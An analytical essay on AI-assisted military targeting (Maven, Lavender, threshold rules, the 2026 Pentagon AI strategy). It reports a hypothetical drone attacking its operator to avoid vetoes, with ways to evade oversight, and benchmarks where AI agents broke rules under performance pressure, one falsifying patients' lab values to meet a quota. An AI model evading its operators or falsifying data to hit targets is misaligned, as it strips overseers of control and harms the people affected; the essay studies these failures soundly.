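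In an early program of this kind, SKYNET, the US National Security Agency searched phone records from Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. Slides leaked by Edward Snowden and published by The Intercept in 2015 show Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, as one of the program's high-scoring results and label him a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan denied being a member. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militant leaders, and a reporter who travels to meet militants has much the same pattern of journeys and calls as a courier. The slides do not show that anyone carried out an attack because of a score.

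### Where the errors come from

In Zaidan's case, the proxy failed because a civilian had his own reasons for showing the sign. The same can happen with images. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) describes a submarine crew using AI to classify a fishing boat seen through the periscope. The "military" and "civilian" scores are too close to decide between, because a harpoon on the boat has raised the military score. A heatmap, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the result, lets the crew see the reason. Anneken, Burkart and their colleagues, who work for the German sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, designed this scenario to illustrate good practice, so it is not a test of a working system. It also ends well only because the result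 was visibly uncertain. If the harpoon had raised the military score further, the crew would have seen a clear "military" result and had less reason to look at the heatmap.

Training labels cause a different kind of error. Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but if labellers consistently mark well-drilling rigs as rocket launchers, the model learns to do the same, and a test on images with the same labels counts the mistake as a success. A label can also be too broad. A model trained on the payroll definition in the earlier example will identify clerks as well as fighters, and the same problem arises with Lavender. Viveros Álvarez raises the possibility that biased data could lead a system to treat all civilian men as combatants. This could happen if the labelled fighters were all adult men and most of the labelled civilians were women and children, because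 the model could then score well on the training data by classifying every adult man as a fighter.

A model most needs to learn from civilians who look like fighters, but they are usually rare in the data, so an average error rate can hide how often the model wrongly flags them. Suppose a classifier examines 1,900 civilian pickups, 100 of which carry long pipes for drilling wells. It wrongly flags 18 of the 1,800 ordinary pickups and 60 of the 100 with pipes. The false positive rate is about 4 per cent overall but 60 per cent for the pickups with pipes. A test would reveal this only if it included enough of those pickups and reported their results separately.

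Viveros Álvarez also suggests that if fighters misused one school bus or ambulance, a system might come to treat all of them as legitimate objectives. A single case would normally have little effect if the training data included thousands of varied examples of ambulances. The error is more likely if the data contain only a handful of ambulances, or if the developers kept only images that analysts had saved because they showed military activity.

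Models also do worse in places that differ from those in their training images. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rates dropped from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Developers may not notice that a model depends on the contrast between a person and the ground, because that contrast helps it identify people in every image they have. The algorithms also performed poorly with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Collecting new examples takes time, because training one algorithm might require 10,000 accurately labelled images.

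War changes the behaviour that programs use to score people. Families who flee an offensive travel at night, change phones and crowd into unfamiliar houses. A model trained on peacetime records, in which few civilians behaved like this, may treat the behaviour as a sign of membership in an armed group.

Camouflage mainly makes the software miss targets, but it also raises the share of civilian vehicles among those it flags. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets on his front because the rest are camouflaged. If the fighters in the earlier example conceal half of the 80 pickups that the software would have flagged, the list contains 40 fighters' vehicles and the same 190 civilian ones, since civilians seldom hide their cars from drones. The civilian share rises from 70 to 83 per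 cent. Fighters who switch to ordinary vans add to the problem by making every van more suspicious. An enemy may also try to deceive the software directly. Viveros Álvarez mentions inputs designed to make a system classify civilian infrastructure as a military objective.

All these errors would be easier to correct if armed forces reliably found out whom they had hit. Developers train and test a model against a record of correct answers, which they call the ground truth. That record becomes circular if the decision to attack someone counts as evidence that he was a fighter. Suppose that a force strikes 100 flagged pickups, 70 of them civilian, and records everyone killed as a fighter unless somebody proves otherwise. If relatives prove it in five cases, the recorded false discovery rate is 5 per cent, while the true rate is 70 per cent. If the developers then add the other 95 strikes to the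 training data as confirmed targets, 65 of those new examples are civilian.

Officially, the Barisha raid harmed no civilians, so a data set that took its labels from official findings would include the van struck there as a correctly chosen target. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the case for training. But the basis of the official finding became public only through an NPR investigation and a lawsuit, and few strikes receive that much attention.

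### How accurate Project Maven is

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Military Times, which attributes the figures to Pentagon data, Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the figures come from tests and that the analysts were working with the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that had used Maven in live-fire exercises. It adds that the training data emphasized deserts and that the success rate dropped in other environments, which fits the contrast between Afghanistan and the Philippines.

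Neither account gives the number of images, the mix of objects or the rules for marking an answer as correct, which limits what can be learned from the percentages about misclassification. A system that found 60 of 100 tanks and never flagged a civilian vehicle could have a success rate of 60 per cent, and its errors would leave enemy tanks in action. A system that named 60 of 100 objects correctly but mistook some buses for tanks could have the same rate, and its errors could lead to the bombing of a bus. Identifying an object as a "pickup" or "tank" is also only the early part of the inference, and doesn't establish whether fighters are using the pickup.

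The 60 and 84 per cent figures measure the software and the analysts separately, but analysts are meant to check Maven's detections. The gap therefore does not show that using Maven made targeting less accurate either. Analysts using Maven might find everything that they and the software would find separately, or they might accept mistakes that they would not have made alone.

A figure from the project's early deployment is closer to a false discovery rate, because it measures errors among the things the software flagged. At the end of 2017, Maven's team deployed its first algorithms on drone footage in Somalia, where the special operators found them useless and disconnected them. The operators later found that the models could sometimes help by detecting people and vehicles, but the detections were wrong more than half the time, according to Kraus. This figure still differs from the share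 of civilians among suspected fighters, because a wrong detection may be a rock that the software labelled as a person.

Software can also give a wrong answer a high score. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program, separate from these tests of Maven, was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, Military Times reports. Engineers call a score calibrated if about 90 per cent of all the cases that receive 0.90 are correct, and likewise for other scores. An officer who read this program's 90 per cent as a probability would have expected one answer in ten to be wrong, when about three in four were. Calibration on one set of data does not guarantee calibration on another, so a high threshold does not by itself keep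 errors low in a new setting.

These numbers are old by the standards of AI, and current models may do much better. No later accuracy percentage for Maven appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over the project's image analysis in January 2023, claims "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, was more specific about speed. He said that one targeting cell in an exercise had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System's performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. However, that assessment measured how much a small staff could accomplish, not how many of its targets were correctly identified.

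### Whether more sources close the gap

Defenders of these systems can reply that nobody should judge a pickup from one image, and that platforms like Maven exist mainly to combine sources. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by Manson that CSIS cites, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number had since grown significantly. Cukor has said that before such technology, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analyzing it. An analyst who no longer has to collect printouts from separate terminals could use the time to check whether a pickup's driver is a builder. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it cites no error rates to support this.

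The reply is right in principle. In the example of the 2,000 pickups, overnight parking left 80 fighters' vehicles and 190 civilian ones on the list. Analysts could then add a second sign, a phone on board that calls numbers linked to the armed group. If 80 per cent of the fighters' pickups and 10 per cent of the civilian ones carry such a phone, regardless of where they park, 64 fighters' vehicles and 19 civilian ones remain on the list. The civilian share falls from 70 to 23 per cent, but the list now misses 36 of the 100 fighters' pickups.

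The improvement depends on the second sign appearing "regardless of where they park". People who live beside a base park near it and also phone their neighbours, some of whom are fighters. If half of the 190 civilian vehicles show the second sign for this reason, 95 stay on the list with the 64 fighters' vehicles, and 60 per cent of the list is still civilian. For these civilians, both signs result from where they live, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Adding more feeds helps much less if those feeds also reflect where people live. Evidence of civilian use, such as a builder's licence or footage of the pickup delivering bricks, would help most, but a platform that collects signs of military activity may not search for it.

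The case for combining sources is strongest for buildings, because they leave public traces. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) argues that a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike on the school at Minab, which appeared in Iranian business listings. Former military officials among his sources blame the human-led process that built the target list. His argument implies that more automation, of the right kind, would have protected the children.

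The information also has to reach the targeting system. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the changes at the Minab site in 2019 in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. At least two intelligence databases had never been linked to that database. A platform with 179 sources can therefore still lack the note that identifies a building as a school, and its users may assume that somebody has checked because the map shows no warning.

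A van on the road has no website or business listing to check. At Barisha, the most useful additional source would have been footage from the previous hour, which analysts might have used to trace the van back to the olive press. Such footage may not have existed, because most of the surveillance was trained on al-Baghdadi's compound.

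## What happens when efficiency is what the system optimises

A person or vehicle becomes a target only if its score reaches a threshold that somebody has set. The argument's second premise is that a system tuned for efficiency sets that threshold with too little regard for civilians. How plausible this is depends on what "efficiency" means, because people use the word for at least four quantities, which put civilians at risk in different ways.

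### Four meanings of efficiency

Speed here means how quickly a strike follows the first sighting. Working faster usually leaves less time for checks, but it can also prevent errors. For example, a taxi's passengers change, so an attack within minutes of a correct identification is less likely to hit the wrong people than an attack an hour later. Faster strikes endanger civilians mainly when staff save time by dropping a check, and much less when they save it by connecting two databases.

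Measuring success by the number of targets on a list, or by how fast the list grows, is flawed because a misclassified civilian counts as much as a fighter. A unit that must supply 100 targets a day and has run out of clear cases can meet its quota only by accepting weaker ones.

The effect of saving analysts' time is harder to judge. The saved time protects civilians if analysts spend it on checks, but not if the force gives them three times as many targets to review.

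Mission reward is a number that measures military results, such as enemy missile launchers destroyed. Developers can use it to train a program or to compare plans. Killing a civilian, such as a builder, earns no reward, but unless the designers add a penalty, it reduces the reward only by wasting a missile and some time. Where munitions are cheap and plentiful, that reduction is close to zero.

A force can pursue any of these and still protect civilians, provided that it gives errors against them a weight of their own.

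### The threshold rule

Suppose that a program has examined a man and that the probability that he is a fighter is *p*. Let *B* be the cost of missing a fighter and *C* the cost of flagging a civilian, in the same units. Leaving the man off the list is a mistake only if he is a fighter, so its expected cost is *p* × *B*. Flagging him is a mistake only if he is a civilian, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

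(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *B*

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *C* < *p* × (*B* + *C*), so the program should flag him when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If wrongly flagging a civilian is nine times as bad as missing a fighter, *C* = 9*B* and the threshold is 0.9. If it is a quarter as bad, *C* = *B*/4 and the threshold is 0.2. A man with a 0.2 probability of being a fighter is four times as likely to be a civilian, but the program still flags him. If the designers leave civilians out of the calculation, *C* is zero and the program flags everyone with any chance of being a fighter.

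The threshold for flagging someone depends only on how bad it is to miss a fighter relative to flagging a civilian, and any threshold implies such a ratio even if nobody has written it down. Whoever sets a threshold of 0.2 acts as if missing a fighter were four times as bad as flagging a civilian. A force can therefore change the weight it gives to civilians by changing the threshold, without retraining the system, as the Israeli military reportedly did with Lavender in Gaza.

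The rule belongs to decision theory and is not a legal standard. Humanitarian law prohibits attackers from targeting a known civilian, however large the military gain. The rule applies where there is doubt, and it resembles Norway's approach of weighing the doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

In a decision support system, the expected harm from a wrong flag also depends on the people who review it. Suppose that the harm of attacking a civilian is set at 9*B*, and that the developers expect reviewers to remove nine out of ten wrongly flagged civilians while keeping all the fighters. The expected harm from a wrong flag is then 0.9*B*, and the threshold falls from 0.9 to about 0.47. This is reasonable if the reviewers are that good. If they approve nearly everything because they assume that the software is already strict, they are relying on a threshold that the developers lowered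 because they expected careful review.

### An example with a million adults

A threshold's effect on a target list also depends on the base rate. In a hypothetical territory of 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 (3 per cent) are fighters and 970,000 are civilians. The force can run its program with a strict or a loose threshold.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fighters detected | 90 per cent | 95 per cent |
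| False positive rate | 1 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Fighters flagged | 27,000 | 28,500 |
| Civilians flagged | 9,700 | 29,100 |
| Everyone flagged | 36,700 | 57,600 |
| False discovery rate | 26 per cent | 51 per cent |

Even on the strict list, about a quarter of the people are civilians, because so few people in the population are fighters. Loosening the threshold adds 1,500 fighters and 19,400 civilians, or about 13 civilians for each additional fighter. About half of the people on the longer list are civilians, but among the 20,900 people added, the share is 93 per cent. By the threshold rule, the change makes sense only to someone who thinks missing a fighter is about 13 times as bad as flagging a civilian.

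Most measures of efficiency would nevertheless improve. The number of targets rises by 57 per cent, and a mission reward that counts only fighters found rises by almost 6 per cent. With 36,700 hours for review, staff could spend an hour on each name on the short list but only 38 minutes on each name on the long one, which a productivity report would show as more targets per analyst. Only a count of the civilians listed would reveal the damage, and the force would not have that count, because it would not have listed people it knew to be civilians.

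The example makes the software look worse than it would if analysts screened only people they already suspected for other reasons, rather than a whole population. If they ran the strict version on 10,000 such people, 3,000 of them fighters, it would flag 2,700 fighters and 70 civilians, so less than 3 per cent of the list would be civilian. That figure assumes the false positive rate stays at 1 per cent, which is optimistic, because civilians who have already attracted suspicion tend to resemble fighters.

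### Penalties and hard limits

Developers can make a program account for civilians with a penalty, which lowers the value of a strike, or with a hard limit, which rules out certain strikes regardless of their value.

The term *C* in the threshold rule is a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 9 points for wrongly flagging a civilian and 1 point for missing an ordinary fighter, which gives a threshold of 0.9. If the penalty for missing a senior commander is 100 points, the threshold for someone who is either the commander or a civilian is 9/109, or about 0.08. The program will then flag a man who is almost 92 per cent likely to be a civilian. Doubling the penalty for flagging a civilian to 18 points raises this threshold only to 0.15. Whatever finite penalty is set, a valuable enough target can bring the threshold close to zero. A rule never to flag anyone whose probability of being a fighter is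 below 0.9 would apply whether the suspected target was a commander or an ordinary fighter.

A serious argument for penalties is that a hard limit ignores the consequences of doing nothing. If a man beside a road is 85 per cent likely to be holding a detonator as a convoy approaches, a program that requires 90 per cent certainty will not attack him, and everyone in the first truck may die. The law uses both, since distinction is a hard limit and proportionality works like a penalty. A program that has only penalties will allow an attack on civilians whenever the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

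Some armed forces use a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the expected number of civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008 a value of 35 sent decisions on urban strikes as far up as the US Secretary of Defense. The cut-off limits who may approve a strike but does not rule it out. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch research centre HCSS, warns that the speed and scale of AI may worsen the risks of reducing judgements about incidental harm to numbers. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that relying too heavily on computational models could displace the contextual judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal.

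Cut-off values also do little against misclassification, because the estimate counts the target himself as a fighter. If the program has wrongly flagged a builder who lives with his wife and three children, the estimate for a strike on his house is four civilian deaths, although the strike would kill five civilians. A rule that requires higher approval only for estimates above four would not cover this strike.

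### When the probabilities are wrong

A limit of 0.9 applies to the program's reported confidence, which may be far from the true probability. The experimental US Air Force program that reported 90 per cent confidence would have met that limit even though most of its answers were wrong.

Moving a program to a population with a smaller share of fighters can produce the same failure, even if nothing else changes. Suppose developers calibrate the scores on a group in which 30 per cent are fighters, and nine out of ten people who score 0.90 are fighters. In that group, the odds that a person is a fighter are 3 to 7 before considering the evidence and 9 to 1 for a person who scores 0.90, so the evidence behind that score multiplies the odds by 21. The force then runs the program on a whole population in which 3 per cent are fighters. The odds start at 3 to 97, and the same evidence raises them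 to 63 to 97. Only 39 per cent of people with that evidence are fighters, but the program still gives them all a score of 0.90, so they all meet the limit.

A force that selects the people with the highest scores will tend to overestimate how many of them are fighters. Suppose that each of 1,000 men has a 50 per cent chance of being a fighter, but noise in the data raises half of the scores to 0.7 and lowers the other half to 0.3. The scores are correct on average. But if the force wants 100 targets, it will choose men with scores of 0.7, all of which are too high. It will expect 70 fighters and get about 50. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. In a real population the men's chances of being fighters differ, and the highest scores include strong cases as well as overestimates. But where fighters are rare, far more civilians than fighters have scores that an error could push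 to the top.

A score calibrated for the population it is used on already allows for this effect. Developers have technical methods for correcting other scores, but these depend on knowing who the flagged people really were. The same problem affects software that compares plans. If a program searches thousands of possible strikes for the most valuable one within a limit on civilian deaths, it will tend to select strikes whose estimated death toll is too low, such as one on an apartment block that the database wrongly lists as empty. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is to find such an error.

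### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In a well-known story from 2023, an AI system pursues its reward at the expense of the people in charge of it. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, quoted in Willison (2023), a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on whether to attack. Because its training had rewarded destroying the sites, the drone treated a "no-go" from the operator as interference with its mission and attacked the operator.

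No such simulation took place. After the story spread online, Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes him as adding that "We've never run that experiment". The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved.

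Suppose, as a thought experiment, that a drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys and nothing for obeying an order not to attack. It misses out on 10 points whenever the operator vetoes a strike, so it can raise its expected total by preventing vetoes. A penalty for attacking the operator would discourage that method if it exceeded the points the drone could gain from many further strikes, but the drone could still prevent vetoes in other ways, such as disabling the radio link. Giving points only for strikes that the operator has approved would remove the reason to escape control, but the drone could then gain by influencing what the operator approves.

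That last possibility matters most for decision support systems, which have no weapons of their own. A developer might train one to increase the share of its nominations that officers approve. It could do this by nominating better targets, or by omitting details that make officers hesitate from its summaries. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained targeting software this way.

### Language models choosing targets

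Drinkall tested how language models treat civilians when they make military decisions. Three commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each played through 30 simulated crises. In each crisis, one model controlled six invented countries for 14 turns, and each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets such as an airbase, five on dual-use targets such as a railway station, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

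Llama 3.1 chose at least one civilian target in 66.7 per cent of its crises, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 16.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.5 civilian strikes per crisis, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 0.9, out of at most 252 actions. All three struck dual-use targets much more often, about 15 to 17 times per crisis, though such strikes can be lawful. The models also chose more harmful targets as the crises went on, with the average expected death toll of a strike on a dual-use or civilian target rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall assigned each type of target a death toll based on three historical attacks, so these figures are useful for comparison but not for predicting real casualties.

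None of these strikes was a misclassification, because the refugee camp was labelled as one in the list of actions. The result concerns how much weight the models gave to civilians, the subject of the second premise. But it cannot show that efficiency was the cause, because Drinkall did not compare models under pressure for speed or volume with models under no such pressure, and there were no human players for comparison. He also acknowledges that the list may have encouraged aggression, since half of its options were strikes.

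*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Three language models judged the answers against checklists written by experts in military law. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, making lawful recommendations in 92 per cent of the cases where a legal constraint applied. Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, small enough to run on a laptop, did so in 31 per cent. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27 per cent and indiscriminate targeting of civilians 19 per cent. All three judges were also among the nine models tested, which is a reason for caution about small differences in the scores.

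The study also measured how compressing a model affects its speed and legal compliance. Compression stores a model's internal numbers less precisely so that a force can run it on a device in the field. Li, Wang and colleagues reduced three small models from 16 bits per number to 4. The models answered about a third faster, but their legal compliance fell by more than 60 per cent. Llama 3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. Fewer than 15 per cent of the compressed models' answers arrived within the researchers' tactical limit of five seconds. These models performed badly even before compression, so the result is weak evidence about large models on a server.

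Models also gave worse tactical advice about insurgencies than about wars between states. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.93 for wars between states and 0.81 for insurgencies. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of telling who is a combatant when fighters wear no uniform and may include armed children or elderly people. Their score measures tactical quality, not the share of civilians whom a model mistook for irregular fighters. The researchers also found that the more often a model named the relevant legal constraints, the more often it complied with them. They infer that most violations came from failing to notice a constraint rather than knowingly breaking it.

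### Agents under pressure to meet a performance target

An AI agent is a language model that can carry out a task in many steps by running commands and changing files. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 40 simulated workplace tasks in fields such as health care, logistics and finance. In each task, the agent had rules to follow and a performance target that it could reach more easily by breaking the rules.

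An agent running MiniMax-M2.7 had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial. Of the 55 patients in the database, 30 were eligible and the other 25 had a laboratory value of 10.5, just above the cut-off of 10. The agent treated these 25 values as data entry errors without any evidence, and replaced them with lower ones to meet its quota. A targeting agent with a quota of fighters could similarly alter the data on people who do not qualify.

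Violation rates ranged from zero in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models broke rules in at least a quarter of their runs. Each task came in two wordings, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only mentioned the target and what depended on it. In tasks that agents completed in both wordings, they broke rules in 34 per cent of cases under the first and 29 per cent under the second. Ignorance does not seem to have been the main cause, because when the researchers later asked the models to judge their own runs, seven of the 11 models with violations rated at least 82 per cent of those violations as unethical. Li, Fung and colleagues conclude that training should make rules limit the strategies open to an agent, instead of treating them as penalties to trade off against the reward.

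Their experiment had no version without a performance target, so it cannot show how many of the violations the pressure caused. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with and without pressure to finish their tasks. The tasks were set in 97 invented workplace scenarios, in which an agent could fully complete the work only by breaking a rule. The pressure consisted of instructions to see the task through and up to six automated reminders if the agent stopped early. With pressure, the violation rate rose from 32.2 to 43.6 per cent when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7 to 8.5 per cent when the user had stated it in the request.

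Pressure therefore increased violations, but most of them would probably have happened without it, and the location of the rule mattered more. In 98.3 per cent of the violations of document rules under pressure, the agent had seen the rule in its working material before it first used a work tool. In the runs the researchers examined more closely, the agents most often cited the user's goal to justify the violation. Many also used an emergency procedure when the situation did not meet its conditions.

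A targeting agent would face a similar situation. An officer might ask for ten missile launcher targets by noon, while the no-strike list and the note that a building is now a school are in separate databases. The shortened procedure for dynamic targets could be the emergency route. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) suggests that deadlines and scarce resources can lead agents to trade safety for results even when nobody asks for anything harmful.

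### From experiments to fielded systems

These results are mainly relevant to software that drafts plans and proposes strikes. Drinkall describes one such project, the Pentagon's Thunderforge, which uses language-model agents for planning and wargaming with human oversight. The results do not apply to an object detector or a scoring model like Lavender, which does not plan or choose between a goal and a rule. For those systems, the threshold rule is a better guide to failures than any experiment with agents.

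The percentages do not predict how often a fielded system would fail, because the researchers deliberately built tasks in which the goal conflicts with a rule, and nobody knows how often such conflicts arise in a command post. Officers would also see most proposals before anyone acted on them. A military version of a model might comply better than the commercial one if its developers trained it on the law, or comply less well if they removed its restrictions.

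Small changes in the set-up can also alter the results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. In the study by Li, Fung and colleagues, two tasks required nearly the same statistical check, but agents broke the rules in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal article and in 4.5 per cent when preparing a grant application. Comparisons with people are rare. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

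The differences between models may be the most useful finding for buyers of such systems. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same performance targets as Grok 4.20 and broke no rules in 80 runs. Pressure for results does not always lead to violations, so the second premise is a claim about how particular systems are built and tested, not a general law.

### The January 2026 strategy memo

How much weight a force gives to errors also depends on what its leaders ask for. On 9 January 2026, US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth sent senior Pentagon leaders a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Under the heading "Speed Wins", the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future. It concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

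The memo does not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. The sentence is about how quickly to adopt AI, not how certain to be of a target, although it resembles a claim that *B* is larger than *C*. An officer could install a new model within weeks and still set its threshold at 0.9.

The memo's case for speed is mainly about competition. The United States leads its adversaries in computing power, private investment, AI models and data from two decades of operations. Hegseth wants to build on that lead by giving soldiers new tools, collecting their feedback within days and updating the software faster than an enemy can adapt. He also writes that commercial models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", which implies that waiting would also leave soldiers with older models that make more mistakes. Emil Michael,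 the under secretary for research and engineering, takes a similar view. According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), he has stressed that the department has historically used too little AI.

Newer models do not always follow rules better, however. Li, Fung and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that violation rates fell in five families and rose in four. The rate for OpenAI's GPT rose from 6.3 per cent in version 5.1 to 21.2 per cent in version 5.5. This is a reason to test each new model before using it for targeting, but the memo leaves little time to do so. It requires the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and it lists testing and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement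 that is not in a statute. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth said that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". He also said that it would use AI within the laws that govern its activities, so the duty to verify targets still applies.

The strategy sets up seven priority projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The department's chief digital and AI office must define measures of deployment speed and operational cycle time for all seven projects and report on them monthly.

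Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, object that this measures success by the rate of adoption, not by reliability or performance. They also point out that the memo offers no detailed guidance on complying with the laws of armed conflict. The first criticism is slightly overstated, because the memo also calls for measures of "mission impact" and for benchmarks of whether models give objectively truthful answers. But it names no measure of how often a system mistakes civilians for fighters. If a project leader reports cycle times every month but no error rate, dropping a check improves the reported figure, and any errors that result do not appear in the report. The memo refers to classified annexes, so the department may be tracking such errors without publishing them.

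## Lavender: people in Gaza scored as militants

According to Israeli officers, a targeting program called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. On days when the officers had run short of people to attack, they reportedly lowered the program's threshold. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets spoke to him anonymously. The Guardian also ran the story, but its article isn't independent confirmation because it drew on the same reporting, as *What War by A.I. Actually Looks Like* (2024), a New York Times opinion column, points out.

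### How the program learned whom to mark

In earlier wars, the officers said, only senior commanders were "human targets", people the military was permitted to kill at home even with civilians around them. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of a man's rank, find his address and find out when he was home. After Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240 on 7 October 2023, the army reportedly made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target. Staff could check a few dozen commanders by hand but not tens of thousands of junior members, most of whom Israel had never routinely tracked.

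In a book published under a pen name in 2021, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, called human staff a "bottleneck" and proposed a machine that learns the features of known militants and looks for them in everyone else. His examples included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. In wartime, the last two also fit many displaced families. The book does not mention Lavender, and the actual list of features Lavender uses is not public.

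A 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University is firmer evidence, because +972 obtained the footage and slides. The head of the unit's data science centre, "Colonel Yoav", described a program that rated Palestinians by their similarity to known Hamas members. His team ranked the results and chose a threshold. In May 2021, it used the program to identify commanders of missile squads. He stressed that people made the final decisions.

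Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, an interview about their research paper on Lavender, identify the technique as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers label known members and leave everyone else unlabelled, because they do not know who else belongs. The model therefore has no confirmed civilians to learn from, such as a militant's brother labelled "not a fighter". Developers also cannot calculate the false positive rate from this data, because an unlabelled man with a high score may be a civilian or an unidentified fighter, and only a separate investigation can establish which.

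Lavender's training labels may have been wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Such people are civilians unless their role includes fighting, and a model trained to treat them as militants will flag others like them. The officers said Lavender did wrongly flag police and civil defence workers, along with militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

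### A threshold that moved with demand

Lavender's scores ran from 1 to 100. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said his superiors shouted at the staff to bring them more targets. The list peaked at about 37,000 people, but the number kept changing, partly because the definition of a Hamas operative changed. When the definition was broader, according to B., the program flagged civil defence personnel and police officers, who he thought posed little danger to soldiers and were not worth the bombs.

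If B. is right, this is what the second premise predicts. Under the threshold rule, lowering the threshold makes sense only if missing a fighter has become worse or wrongly flagging a civilian has become less bad. When aircraft are idle, a strike diverts less from other missions, which could be a reason to attack less important fighters. But idle aircraft do not make a man just below yesterday's threshold more likely to be a fighter, or his death less serious if he is not.

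Demand for targets also reportedly drove decisions about whom to track. A program called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a marked person entered his family home, where the air force could bomb him. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Looking back, he thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to make.

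One officer justified accepting errors by arguing that verifying a target was worth an intelligence officer's time only if the target was a senior commander. For a junior militant, he said, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it", and the army had to accept some mistaken attacks. Three officers said that the army also saved its expensive bombs by using only unguided ones against junior suspects, and that the unguided bombs usually destroyed the whole house. Two said that in the first weeks it permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect. The army therefore used its less precise weapons on the men whose identity it had checked least, in houses with their relatives inside.

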